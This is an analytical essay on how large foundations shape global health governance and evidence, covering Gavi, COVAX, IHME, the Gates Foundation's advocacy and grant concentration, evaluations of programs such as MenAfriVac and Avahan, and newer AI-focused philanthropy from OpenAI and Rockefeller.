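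By then Gavi was short of money. It had asked donors for $11.9 billion for 2026–2030, but a pledging summit in June 2025 raised much less. The total had reached $9.5 billion when Health Policy Watch published *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Meanwhile, Gavi's estimate of its needs had risen to $13 billion, according to Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi’s board trying to fill the gaps*. Gavi was also cutting 115 full-time jobs.

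Gavi's cuts reduced its support for WHO and UNICEF, even though both have permanent seats on its board. Gavi gave recipient governments more freedom to choose among vaccines and demanded that they pay more of the cost. The poorest countries kept their existing vaccine schedules but would have to wait longer for additions, while some better-off countries lost support. allAfrica's *Kenya: Gavi to Boost Funding for Fragile States Despite Tight Budget* (2025) reported that Gavi also planned to spend 15 percent more in fragile and humanitarian settings. Those choices broadly favor the countries with the least power on the board, which is evidence against the idea that large donors simply take what they want. In July 2026 Gavi (2026) kept its target of reaching 500 million children, despite having less money.

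### COVAX

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether such an alliance could get poor countries a scarce product that rich countries also wanted. In 2020 Gavi, the WHO and CEPI set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world. CEPI funds vaccine research, and the Gates Foundation and Wellcome had helped to found it. Richer countries could buy vaccines through COVAX, and donors would pay for 92 poorer ones. COVAX planned to offer every participating country enough for a fifth of its population before any received more. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

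Gavi did the buying, and its board had the final say over the money. The countries paying for themselves had a council, and the poorer countries shared a separate group with donors, but both bodies could only advise. WHO and Gavi staff worked out who should get each batch, and an independent panel checked the result.

The first COVAX doses reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain had started vaccinating. Supplies then ran short, and by early September COVAX had delivered only about 240 million doses and had cut its forecast for the year to roughly 1.4 billion. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. Gavi (2024) puts the final total at 2 billion doses for 146 countries. That matches the original target, but COVAX took until it closed at the end of 2023 to reach it.

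One explanation for COVAX's early shortage of doses is that rich countries bought up the supply. They signed contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, and some ordered enough to vaccinate their people several times over. Canada did this and also took doses from COVAX. Another explanation is that India held back exports in the spring of 2021, during a severe wave of infections. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under license, for most of its early supply.

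Both events would have done less damage if COVAX had been better designed. It let its richer members buy vaccines elsewhere, so joining cost them little and barely committed them to anything. It also depended on donations that arrived over many months, and it placed a very large order with one company in a country that might need the doses itself.

The Indian export ban alone cannot account for the delay in COVAX deliveries. About three-quarters of COVAX's first billion doses arrived after early September 2021, but India resumed exports to it only in late November. Much of the increase therefore came from other factories and from doses that rich countries had bought and then donated. World production also grew quickly that year, so the shortage would have eased somewhat anyway. In the spring, however, other governments were already vaccinating young adults while health workers in much of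 Africa waited.

More seats for recipients on Gavi's board would not have changed this. Some of the governments holding donor seats were bidding against COVAX, and no vote at Gavi could make them give up a contract. Money was not enough either, because it came too late to buy an early place in the queue. In July 2025 COVAX's pandemic vaccine pool still held $1.9 billion, according to Gavi's *Financial update including forecast* (2025).

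### The case for boards with recipients on them

For all their faults, Gavi and the Global Fund give formal votes to people most philanthropies leave out. No health ministry votes on the Gates Foundation's board of trustees, and the guests at Rockefeller's 1979 Bellagio meeting answered to no recipient country. Gavi publishes its board minutes, so anyone can follow its argument over a shortfall. At the Global Fund, recipients and civil society can veto a policy. The veto doesn't seem to have slowed the Fund much, since it approved its first grants in April 2002, three months after its board first met.

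McNeill and Sandberg (2014) studied how WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank came to cooperate in Gavi. They call the Gates Foundation's money crucial but argue that trust between the organizations also mattered, and that "buying cooperation" is too simple a description.

Critics answer that a funder can sit on several of these boards at once. Eight organizations, known as the H8, meet privately to discuss global health: WHO, UNICEF, the UN's population and AIDS agencies, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, Gavi and the Global Fund. The foundation also votes on the boards of two other members. Tichenor and Sridhar (2018) argue in *Global health disruptors* that global health has no mechanism for dealing with private influence of this kind. The vote the foundation lost in 2005 makes that claim a little too strong, though the loss did it little harm.

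Donor governments had their own reasons for funding health through the new alliances. People Storeng met told her that donors found it easier to exert influence there than through the "unwieldy" intergovernmental system. A British official at a 2011 event praised Gavi as "a good buy". The alliances were partly a way around the World Health Assembly, where poor countries have most of the votes, whereas recipient governments had six of the 27 votes on Gavi's board.

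Vetoes also have limits, since recipients can use them to block a bad rule but not to make donors give money. Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) describes the Global Fund as under pressure from shrinking aid and "the weight of the United States", and warns that the Fund may shift risk onto African countries.

### Who decides in the AI programs

AI developers and their foundation partners have begun to form their own alliances. In July 2026, three nonprofits, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the Agency Fund and Endless Network, launched the AI Commons for Global Health. It grew out of a meeting at Rockefeller's Bellagio Center, where the foundation had hosted the selective care discussion 47 years earlier. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) lists the guests as innovators from poorer countries, technology companies, leading AI developers,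 academics, health organizations, multilateral institutions and funders, with no mention of health ministries.

The founders describe a real problem. A developer in Ghana who wants to build a medical AI tool has little local data and few tests designed for Ghanaian patients. Four working groups are developing shared resources: a marketplace for health data, a free blueprint for tools that help clinicians make decisions, methods for testing AI tools, and guidance for governments on buying them.

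The Commons' governance matters now, even though it has no large fund to distribute. The 1979 meeting had no fund either, and its short list shaped a decade of spending. If ministries adopt the Commons' tests, whoever wrote them will have influenced which products qualify, and AI developers that attended the first meeting may want to sell those products. The announcement names no governing board or voting rule, and gives an associate director's email address for anyone interested. That is reasonable for a project a few months old, but the working groups are already active. The founders could give the ministries that will use the buying guidance a vote on its final text. This would be easy to arrange now and harder once companies have built products around the guidance.

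The other case, Cities Deliver, has $50 million to improve city services with AI. The Rockefeller and OpenAI Foundations announced it in October 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) traces the program to a 2023 meeting it held with OpenAI for more than 40 civic leaders from six continents. The foundation then supported projects in Rio de Janeiro, Cape Town and Cali, Colombia, where researchers forecast dengue outbreaks. The new grants range from $500,000 to $2 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects if all the money goes to grants.

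Nonprofits apply for the grants together with a city government. According to Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026), RF Catalytic Capital, a Rockefeller affiliate, makes the grants, sets their size, and pays nothing directly to cities. Rockefeller's old health division generally built up government departments, but in the new program a city is a partner without control of the budget. The program's rules rightly require applicants to find a willing city, but they leave the city's finances unchanged. If Cali wants to keep its dengue forecasts after the grant ends, it will need its own staff and money for them.

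A city's one real power is to refuse to take part. This protects it from a project it dislikes, but doesn't help if its most urgent need falls outside the four themes of public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement, or if its nonprofits can't write a strong proposal. Civic leaders could give advice, as the poorer countries in COVAX could. They spoke at the 2023 meeting, and their requests for talent and tools influenced the program.

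The two foundations could copy the Global Fund's rule on a small scale. They could set up a ten-member selection panel, with half the members from city governments and community groups that are not applying, and require a majority of each half to approve every grant. The foundations would lose some control over $50 million, which is a tiny fraction of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth.

A panel like that could distribute grants, but it would have no say over computing power, the resource that matters most. COVAX had a fair formula for dividing vaccines but too few doses, because companies and governments controlled the supply. The same could happen if demand for AI computing power outruns supply and a developer has to choose between paying customers and a clinic in Rwanda on free credits. The OpenAI Foundation and the company share most of their directors, so largely the same people would make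 that choice for both. No recipient of either organization's help has a vote on either board.

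## Paying for the research, data and advocacy that set priorities

A board that votes on malaria funding needs to know roughly how many people the disease kills. In many of the countries where it kills the most people, most deaths have no recorded cause, so researchers have to estimate the number. Whoever pays for the estimate can change how large the problem looks to the board, even without voting or giving orders. The Gates Foundation has paid for such estimates, for a large part of the world's malaria research, and for groups that campaign for foreign aid.

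### Two counts of the world's deaths

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, estimates how much death and illness each of several hundred conditions causes in nearly every country. Its main unit, the disability-adjusted life year, adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighted by severity. Depression and back pain count heavily on this scale, though they rarely kill.

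Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of WHO made the first such estimates for the World Bank in the early 1990s. Murray later ran the work inside WHO, left in 2003, and then argued that an independent body should produce the estimates. He said that WHO's departments were in effect evaluating their own work and that governments pressed WHO to accept bad data. In 2007 the Gates Foundation gave $105 million over ten years to set up IHME, with Murray in charge.

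Colin Mathers managed WHO's rival estimates from 2002 to 2018, so he is hardly neutral. But in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, Mathers (2020) concedes part of Murray's case. WHO departments sometimes interpreted the data in ways that showed progress or helped to raise money, and they had to revise their figures before he would release them. Governments also pressed WHO to change figures. He recalls that senior managers once did not fully resist this pressure, in a dispute over a figure that WHO had borrowed from IHME and could not properly defend.

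WHO began as a partner in IHME's first study. Nine of the 15 original members of the study's scientific core team came from outside IHME. By Mathers's account, five outside members quit around 2011 and 2012 because IHME would not let them see the underlying data or take part in crucial decisions about method. WHO staff then declined to be named as authors of the papers, and WHO did not endorse the results.

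Some of the differences were large. For 2010 IHME estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths and WHO 655,000. For pneumonia in children under five, IHME's figure was 0.85 million and that of WHO's advisers 1.4 million. Tichenor and Sridhar (2020), in *Metric partnerships*, suggest that the foundation's commitment to eradicating malaria may have influenced the malaria estimate. They give no direct evidence, and the pneumonia estimate counts against this, since a foundation that promotes childhood vaccines would have little reason to want a lower estimate of the deaths they prevent. A WHO expert meeting instead attributed the malaria gap to the way IHME interpreted interviews with relatives of the dead.

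The better-supported complaint is that outsiders could not check IHME's work. The Gates Foundation brought the two sides together to discuss their differing estimates of child deaths. Participants recommended running both groups' methods while leaving out one type of data at a time, to see what caused the differences. Mathers says nobody did this because IHME would not share its datasets or software. The foundation was paying IHME $105 million and could have made sharing them a condition of the grant. IHME has since published much more, including computer code, under reporting guidelines that it helped WHO and others to write, but Mathers says it is still impossible in practice to reproduce its results in full.

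In May 2018 WHO and IHME signed an agreement to work toward a single study. IHME (2018) quoted Tedros, WHO's Director-General and a founding member of IHME's board, on a shared commitment to the most accurate data available. Tichenor and Sridhar warn of a "global health data monopoly", in which the Gates Foundation pays for health programs and for nearly all of the work that measures their success. Mathers dislikes WHO's arrangement with IHME but concedes that it makes some sense for WHO to rely on a richer partner when its own money is short.

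The merger is only partial. WHO published its own estimates again in 2020 and 2024. In 2018, a UN expert group stopped WHO from replacing its health coverage index with IHME's because IHME's model was too far removed from countries' own data. The World Bank dropped a similar plan for its human capital index. One of its staff explained that ministers would not recognize the numbers and the Bank would lose its chance to argue for better data collection.

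Still, WHO increasingly relies on IHME's figures, according to Littoz-Monnet (2026), in *Philanthropy is reshaping global health. Here's how*. It is likely to rely on them more as IHME's resources grow relative to its own. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation gives $540 million to UW health institute*, reported a new ten-year grant to IHME in August, the largest gift in the university's history. The grant is worth about $54 million a year, five times the yearly value of the foundation's first, and came as WHO was cutting staff.

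Annabelle Littoz-Monnet, who studies expertise at the Geneva Graduate Institute, worries more about what becomes easy to count than about wrong numbers. In her example, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the businessman Michael Bloomberg's foundation, paid for models of which measures against high blood pressure would bring the best returns, and drug treatment came out ahead. Cutting salt in food received less emphasis, partly because nobody had comparable estimates of its effect. A health minister who then chooses the drugs is following the evidence, without anyone telling the minister what to do.

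But a funder cannot control how others use the data it pays for. Disease-burden estimates have also drawn attention to non-communicable diseases, which the Gates Foundation's grants to WHO largely neglect. Critics use IHME's work too. The ranking of Gates as the third-largest source of health aid in 2024, after the United States and Germany, comes from an IHME database.

### The malaria memo

In February 2008 The New York Times reported on a memo to WHO's Director-General from Arata Kochi, the head of its malaria program. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi feared that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research would weaken peer review and could end WHO's role in making policy. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with their funding linked to that of others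 in the group.

The problem he described can arise even if everyone behaves well. Before WHO recommends a treatment, it needs scientists with no stake in the result to judge the evidence. If most experts on the subject work on connected projects with the same funder, few such scientists are left, however good the conflict-of-interest rules are.

The memo arose partly from a dispute over giving infants a preventive malaria drug at their routine vaccination visits. Gates-backed researchers wanted WHO to recommend it, but Kochi's program thought the evidence was too weak. In 2010, WHO recommended it for places where the parasite had not become too resistant to the drug. So WHO was independent enough to hold out for a time, and the researchers were at least partly right.

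The foundation rejected Kochi's argument, as Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported. Tadataka Yamada, who ran its global health program, told the Times that the foundation encouraged outside review. The foundation gave a similar answer to health activists writing a critical chapter about it, Global Health Watch's *The Gates Foundation*. It said that grantees had to report against agreed milestones and that it often paid for third-party evaluations. That is a fair reply to the charge that the foundation doesn't check its projects, but Kochi was asking who was still independent enough to check them.

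*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) provides the best early evidence of how concentrated the foundation's funding was. McCoy and colleagues found 1,094 global health grants on the foundation's websites, awarded from 1998 to 2007 and worth $8.95 billion. Twenty organizations received 65 percent of the money. Gavi and the Global Fund, which pass most of their money on to countries, account for a good deal of that, but the other 18 still received 54 percent of the remainder. PATH, a Seattle nonprofit that develops health technology, received 47 grants worth $949 million, and McCoy and colleagues wondered whether to call such an organization an agent of the foundation instead of an independent grantee.

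McCoy and colleagues also found that, excluding international bodies, 82 percent of the money went to recipients in the United States and 5 percent to those in low- and middle-income countries. Malaria researchers with large Gates grants objected in a letter to The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They wrote that in six of their programs a Western institution was the official recipient but passed most of the money on to developing countries, and that the foundation reviewed their proposals rigorously. They were right about where the money went, and McCoy and colleagues had listed this problem among the limits of their method. The researchers knew the review process from inside, but they were also the kind of scientists Kochi had been writing about.

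The grant figures therefore show that the conditions for Kochi's problem existed, but not that any reviewer judged a colleague's work too leniently. They also suggest why so many malaria scientists had the same funder. The world spent only about $84 million a year on malaria research in the late 1990s, and the Gates Foundation helped to roughly triple that.

### Ministers, newspapers and campaigners

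European governments provide more than half of the world's official aid, so a foundation that persuades a few of them can move far more money than it spends. In *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries*, de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton (2025) examined how the Gates Foundation goes about this in Britain, France and Germany. They argue that, like states practising network diplomacy, it wins influence abroad by working through charities, universities and the press as well as governments.

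The foundation opened an office in London in 2010 and one in Berlin in 2018. From 2020 to 2023 its representatives had at least 37 meetings with British ministers or the most senior civil servants, eight of them with the prime minister. France and Germany do not publish comparable records. In Germany, though, the foundation declared spending €4.1 million on representing its interests in 2023, and had 26 staff accredited to deal with politicians.

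The researchers also used the foundation's public database to trace its grants, including 261 that it labels as advocacy and policy.

| | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants, 1997–2024 | $3,552 million | $577 million | $627 million |
| Advocacy and policy grants, 2007–2024 | $267 million | $81 million | $33 million |
| Main advocacy grantee | Save the Children | DSW, a charity for reproductive health | Focus 2030, which promotes the UN's development goals |
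| Gates money as a share of its budget | About a third of its policy and advocacy division | More than a quarter (2021) | More than 90% |

The advocacy grants in the table add up to $381 million, about 8 percent of everything the foundation gave in the three countries, though the study's text gives the total as "over $400 million". Most had broad purposes, such as raising support for development aid, but others were more specific. ODI, a British think tank, received two grants worth $12 million to produce "compelling and well substantiated development success stories" and to find untold ones. Newspapers and magazines received $35 million for reporting on global health and development, including $12 million for The Guardian and $6 million for Le Monde.

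The Gates Foundation's Berlin director sits on DSW's board. The Center for Global Development, whose researchers have criticized the way WHO sets its budget, received $24 million from the foundation through the center's European arm. Its analysis may be sound, but views on global health from people without Gates money are quite hard to find.

Lists of meetings and grants show access, but they don't establish influence. De Bengy Puyvallée and her co-authors note that the records don't show what anyone said or what the grant contracts required. Jeff Raikes, a former chief executive of the foundation, told a British parliamentary committee that it is sometimes "hard to say who influenced whom". Governments often sought the foundation out. Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, asked Bill Gates to write a report on paying for development before the 2011 summit in Cannes.

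The strongest evidence that the network is not powerful is that it failed at its most visible task, keeping aid budgets up. Many large donors, including Britain, France and Germany, have cut their aid sharply since 2023, after the foundation had paid for years of campaigns to protect it. The foundation may have had more success in shaping how governments spent what was left, for instance by keeping Gavi popular, but the study was not designed to test that.

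### The evidence for self-censorship

Critics often say that people who depend on the foundation's money keep their doubts to themselves. Global Health Watch wrote of "a profound degree of self-censorship" and said people seemed scared to contradict the foundation even on technical questions. The chapter drew on interviews with 21 experts, all of whom asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. Several described particular incidents and then asked the writers to leave them out. Sophie Harman, a political scientist, calls this the "Bill Chill", and de Bengy Puyvallée and her co-authors mention it as one reason why interview-based research would be difficult.

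So the case rests mostly on interviews, and largely on anonymous ones. Both fear and a grudge could lead someone to ask for anonymity. None of these works compares what researchers published before and after they received a Gates grant, or compares grantees with similar researchers who had no grant. Storeng's story of the Gavi staff who took down their health systems posters is more concrete, but it is one anecdote from a former employee.

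*Navigating uncertainties of death* (Suwalowska, Kingori and Parker, 2023) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers interviewed 47 people about a new kind of autopsy, mainly as used in a $75 million program that the Gates Foundation set up to find out why young children die. Staff take small samples from the body with needles, which more families accept than a full autopsy. Some interviewees questioned the foundation's accountability and its preference for high-profile projects. But the researchers weren't asking about self-censorship, and what people say anonymously is a poor guide to what they would publish.

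Plenty of critics publish under their own names, and having another source of money helps. Tichenor and Sridhar's article on IHME appeared on Wellcome's publishing platform for researchers it funds. Suwalowska and colleagues work at a center that bears Wellcome's name. One large foundation was therefore supporting scrutiny of another. If reliance on one funder discourages criticism, a second or third independent funder would probably do more to reduce that effect than any assurance from the first.

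The best argument for the foundation's money comes from the same interviews, in which many people praised it for funding work that others had neglected. About 60 percent of deaths in poorer countries happen at home, often without a doctor having seen the patient, and nobody had used tissue samples to track child deaths before. Some parents wanted to know where all these people had been while their child was still alive. That is a criticism of the health system, which the program was never meant to replace. The program's findings may still help save other children.

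McCoy and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gates Foundation supplied about a fifth of all research and development money for neglected diseases, in which drug companies see little profit and which governments had mostly left alone. WHO also benefited from its rivalry with IHME. It adopted one of IHME's modeling techniques to estimate homicide rates, and it draws on IHME for most of its figures on years lived with illness. Without IHME, WHO would have faced less pressure to explain its own numbers. That is a reason to be wary of the 2018 agreement, because a single shared study would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

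### Measuring the benefits of AI

AI developers and their nonprofits now pay for some of the data and tests that will help show whether AI has delivered the gains they promise. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, September 2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for open scientific datasets. One recipient, OpenADMET, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes drug molecules, and run competitions in which AI models predict the results. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the files of failed drug programs, which companies usually keep private. The University of North Carolina will collect data from hundreds of tumors to help design personal cancer vaccines.

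These plans are better on access than IHME's early record. The data will be open to OpenAI's competitors and critics. OpenADMET's competitions are also blinded, so entrants make their predictions without seeing the answers and can't tune their models to the test. Everyone should be able to see if OpenAI's models do badly.

The funder still chooses what to measure. The OpenAI Foundation has told future applicants that it favors "connected" data, which follows biology through several steps, along with data that is scarce or direct. Its reasons are sensible, and researchers who need money will shape their proposals to fit. AI is likely to advance fastest where there is good data to train and test it on, so a disease without a dataset may come to look like one that AI cannot help with. Data that tests how well a model predicts drug absorption also doesn't show whether a patient in Kigali can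 get the resulting drug. That requires a different dataset, which somebody else may have to pay for.

OpenAI also produces evidence about its own products. In 2025 it published HealthBench, a test of how well models answer medical questions, which it built with 262 physicians. It co-wrote a study of its technology in the clinics of Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Clinicians who used the tool made fewer errors, but there was no clear difference in how patients fared. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the second result. But a health ministry deciding whether to buy the tool would want at least one study by people OpenAI had not paid, on outcomes the ministry had chosen.

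The OpenAI Foundation's first grants raise the question of self-censorship directly. By March 2026 it had given $40.5 million to more than 200 community nonprofits, about $200,000 each on average, with no strings attached. Several of them belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits that formed in 2025 and opposed the company's restructuring, according to Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026). (Vox's owner has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which the article discloses.)

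Criticizing OpenAI did not rule a group out for a grant, but the grants don't show that the foundation wanted to quiet its critics or that any of them went quiet. The coalition consisted of the sort of local groups the fund was meant to support, so some overlap between its members and the grantees was likely even if nobody at the foundation had looked at the membership list. Because the money is unrestricted, a grantee can keep it without dropping its campaign, though it may still hope for another grant.

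In this case, a researcher could test whether funding discourages criticism without relying on anonymous interviews. The coalition's members took a public position on OpenAI before the grants arrived, and only some of them received one. The researcher could compare both groups' letters, testimony and press statements over the next few years to see whether the grantees become noticeably less critical.

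## What foundation money achieved, and how well it is measured

Defenders of the large foundations tend to answer complaints about earmarked grants and board seats by pointing to results. In a few cases, foundation money helped to cut a disease sharply, and researchers measured the fall well enough to convince a sceptic. The widely quoted totals of lives saved are weaker evidence because they depend on estimates of what would have happened without the programs.

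### How funders count lives saved

Prevented deaths cannot be counted directly, so researchers model the counterfactual, meaning how many people would have died without the program, and subtract the number who did die. Heaton, Komatsu and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the number of HIV infections averted*, accept that averted infections cannot be measured directly either. They extend the trend from before the program and compare it with the epidemic that followed. If the epidemic was about to slow for some other reason, this method wrongly attributes that slowdown to the program.

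The Global Fund uses figures on the services it supports, such as the number of patients on treatment, to estimate how many deaths they prevent. *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (McCoy, Jensen and colleagues, 2013), partly funded by Aidspan, which monitors the Fund, examined this method. In an early estimate, tuberculosis treatment accounted for 67 percent of the lives saved by the end of 2007, HIV drugs for 28 percent and bed nets for 5 percent. Health ministries were treating tuberculosis long before the Fund made its first grant in 2002, so two-thirds of the estimated total depended on how many of those patients would have found treatment anyway.

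Funders also have to share the credit. Suppose a woman in Malawi gets HIV pills from the Global Fund, a US government program pays her nurse, and the health ministry owns the clinic. All three can truthfully count her as a life saved, so adding their totals counts her three times. Dividing the credit by how much each funder paid avoids this but shows little about what each one caused. If the ministry would have bought the pills itself, the Fund's contribution was whatever the ministry did with the money it saved.

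### Hookworm and the Southern economy

In 1910 John D. Rockefeller gave $1 million for a campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anemia, in 11 Southern states. Its teams found that about 40 percent of the people they surveyed were infected, according to *The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission and Hookworm in the American South* (2014). They treated children and promoted the use of proper privies, but ran out of time and money before covering every county.

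The economist Hoyt Bleakley argued in 2007 that the campaign raised schooling and incomes as well as treating hookworm. He compared places that had a lot of hookworm with places that had little. After the campaign, school attendance rose faster in the places with more hookworm, and people born there late enough to benefit earned more as adults. His study became a standard example of how a cheap health program can make a region richer.

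Roodman (2017), in *Replication and Reanalysis of Bleakley (2007)*, rebuilt the dataset from century-old reports because Bleakley could no longer easily access the original. He also used census samples about 100 times larger. He found that the counties with more hookworm did catch up, as Bleakley had reported, but that they had begun to do so around 1880, some 30 years before the campaign. He then tested whether they caught up faster when Rockefeller's teams arrived and more slowly afterwards. With samples like Bleakley's, chance alone would produce as large an upturn in schooling at 1910 about 37 percent of the time. The income gap also closed at a fairly steady rate, with no clear sign of an effect from the campaign.

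A program can pass Roodman's demanding test. His *Malaria eradication in the Americas* (2018) reanalyzed Bleakley's companion study and found that the income gains after malaria eradication largely held up in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. The claim that Rockefeller's hookworm campaign raised schooling and incomes across the South no longer has good support, but that doesn't mean treating the children was pointless. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that published Roodman's summary, continued to recommend deworming charities, relying mainly on an experiment in Kenya.

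### What Gavi added

By its own count, Gavi had reached 640 million children and saved 9 million lives by 2016. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) checked this by comparing changes in vaccination and child deaths between 1995 and 2016 in 51 countries that qualified for Gavi's help throughout and 37 somewhat richer countries that never did. Vaccination and child deaths had followed parallel trends in the two groups before Gavi began in 2000, so the richer countries are a reasonable guide to what would have happened without it.

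| Estimated effect of qualifying for Gavi | All countries, basic controls | All countries, more controls | Countries closest in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccination (percentage points) | +12.0 | +6.8 | +13.9 |
| Measles vaccination (percentage points) | +8.8 | +5.0 | +9.8 |
| Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births | −11.9 | −6.2 | −1.1 |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | −22.5 | −12.2 | −5.2 |

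The vaccination result is fairly solid. It shrinks by almost half with controls for schooling, urbanization and political rights, but it stays positive in every version of the analysis. Gavi paid some governments according to how many children they reported vaccinating, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Household surveys, which do not depend on those reports, still showed gains of 8 points for the combined vaccine and 11 for measles.

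The effect on deaths is less certain. Among the countries closest in income, the fall in deaths is too small to distinguish from zero. With only 30 countries, that comparison could easily miss a real effect. The result could also mean that part of the larger fall came from very poor countries catching up for other reasons. Since vaccines prevent deaths in trials, it would be strange if millions of extra vaccinations had saved nobody, but the figure of 9 million could be far off.

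Jaupart and his co-authors calculate from their main estimate that Gavi saved about 9 million lives, roughly as many as it claims. They also put the cost at $118 per child's life, which is hard to reconcile with that total. Gavi paid out almost $6 billion from 2013 to 2016 alone, which is over $600 for each of those lives even without counting its earlier spending.

*Global vaccine coverage and childhood survival estimates* links vaccines to 45.4 million fewer deaths in 73 Gavi-supported countries between 2000 and 2019, about five times Gavi's figure for a slightly shorter period. Unlike Gavi's, the larger figure covers the effect of vaccines regardless of who paid for them, and most children in these countries were already getting the older vaccines before Gavi existed. A funder that claimed the whole figure would be taking credit for decades of work by health ministries.

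Dykstra and colleagues had earlier compared countries just above and just below Gavi's income limit and found little or no effect for four of five vaccines. Jaupart and colleagues attribute this to the small number of countries near the limit. When they selected countries for their own analysis in a similar way, they found gains about half as large as their main result. Perhaps Gavi matters less to countries that could nearly afford the vaccines themselves.

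They also found that Gavi's general funding did more for vaccination rates than its money for new vaccines, partly because Gavi was already spending much more on the vaccines. So the kind of spending that the Gates Foundation had opposed in the old dispute over health systems on Gavi's board seems to have been a good use of an extra dollar.

### Two vaccines for poor countries

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, kills many young children. Vaccines against such diseases used to reach poor countries ten years or more after rich ones, because companies built factories for customers who could pay. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation tried to shorten the wait with an advance market commitment, which promised $1.5 billion to companies that agreed to supply Gavi countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The subsidy raised the price companies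 received to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. The foundation contributed $50 million, about 3 percent, so its share of the credit depends largely on whether the governments would have acted without it.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the pneumococcal vaccine scheme in 2020. They reported that it had helped immunize more than 150 million children and had saved an estimated 700,000 lives, a figure that comes from a model. Their better evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which came out at about the same time without a similar guarantee. In Gavi countries, pneumococcal vaccination caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination did. But this is a single comparison, and rotavirus vaccines also had supply problems. Kremer was also assessing an idea he had promoted for years.

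The charity Médecins Sans Frontières thought the price far too high. Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in 2009, had sold an earlier version of the vaccine in the United States since 2000, and the charity argued that rich countries had already paid for the research. It asked for $5 per child for all three doses, less than half the capped price. Its critics answered that the guarantee paid for factories, without which countries could not get enough of the existing vaccine. The scheme was also supposed to attract new manufacturers, but the first, the Serum Institute of India, entered the market only after about ten years, at $2 a dose. That price suggests $3.50 was more than a dose would eventually need to cost, but not that any company would have built a factory for $2 a dose in 2009.

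The evidence is stronger for MenAfriVac, a vaccine against the group A meningitis that used to cause huge epidemics in a belt of countries south of the Sahara. In 2001 the Gates Foundation gave $70 million to a partnership between WHO and PATH, a Seattle nonprofit. African health ministers wanted a price below 50 cents, so the partnership designed the vaccine to meet that price, and the Serum Institute manufactured it. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger started mass vaccination in 2010.

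Chad vaccinated some regions before others. During the 2012 epidemic season, the vaccinated regions had about 2.5 meningitis cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 44 in the rest of the country (Daugla et al., The Lancet, 2014). Chad did not choose the regions at random, but it is hard to think of another cause for a 94 percent difference. The share of people carrying the bacterium in their throats also fell by 98 percent. A later study of nine countries found that confirmed group A cases had dropped by more than 99 percent and suspected meningitis of all kinds by 58 percent. Suspected cases fell less because other strains still cause outbreaks.

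### Avahan and its handover

Avahan, which the Gates Foundation launched in India in 2003, aimed to slow the HIV epidemic by focusing on the people most likely to catch or pass on the virus. It paid local organizations to provide condoms, clinics and advice from peers. According to Laga and Vuylsteke (2011), in *Evaluating AVAHAN's design, implementation and impact*, 134 of these organizations trained more than 7,000 peer educators to reach 280,000 sex workers in under three years. Laga and Vuylsteke attribute much of that speed to senior managers from private business, who tracked the work closely and changed it when the data showed a problem.

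In 2011 Ng and colleagues estimated that Avahan had prevented 100,178 HIV infections in five years. One co-author, Christopher Murray, headed IHME, which the Gates Foundation funded along with Avahan. *Assessment of the population-level effectiveness of the Avahan HIV-prevention programme* (Pickles, Boily and colleagues, 2013) used a different model, planned in advance, and estimated that Avahan prevented about 202,000 infections in its first four years, with a plausible range from just under 100,000 to just over 400,000. Both models suggest that Avahan worked, but the second estimate is about twice the first.

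Better early data would have made Avahan's effect easier to measure. Its first survey of sex workers came after services had begun, so it could not record a true baseline, and the foundation did not introduce the program in random order. Laga and Vuylsteke defend both decisions. They doubt it would have been ethical to take blood from a stigmatized group before offering them any help. But they say clinics could have recorded condom use among first-time visitors at very little cost.

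It is also hard to separate Avahan's effect from the government's. *Evaluation of the Avahan HIV prevention initiative in India* (Dandona and Benotsch, 2011) describes Avahan as an addition to a much larger national effort. By 2009 the government had about 1,200 programs of the same type, and Avahan had about 200.

The foundation planned from the start to hand Avahan over to the government, according to *From me to HIV*, a case study of how communities experienced the change. *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015) followed the process. The first tenth of the programs moved in 2009, and the transfer went badly. Preparation began only one to three months beforehand, and the government often issued contracts months late. For later rounds, the foundation allowed an average of six to nine months to prepare and built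 up reserves of condoms and medicines. Afterwards, the programs maintained their contacts with high-risk groups and condom distribution for at least six months, the longest period the evaluators could measure.

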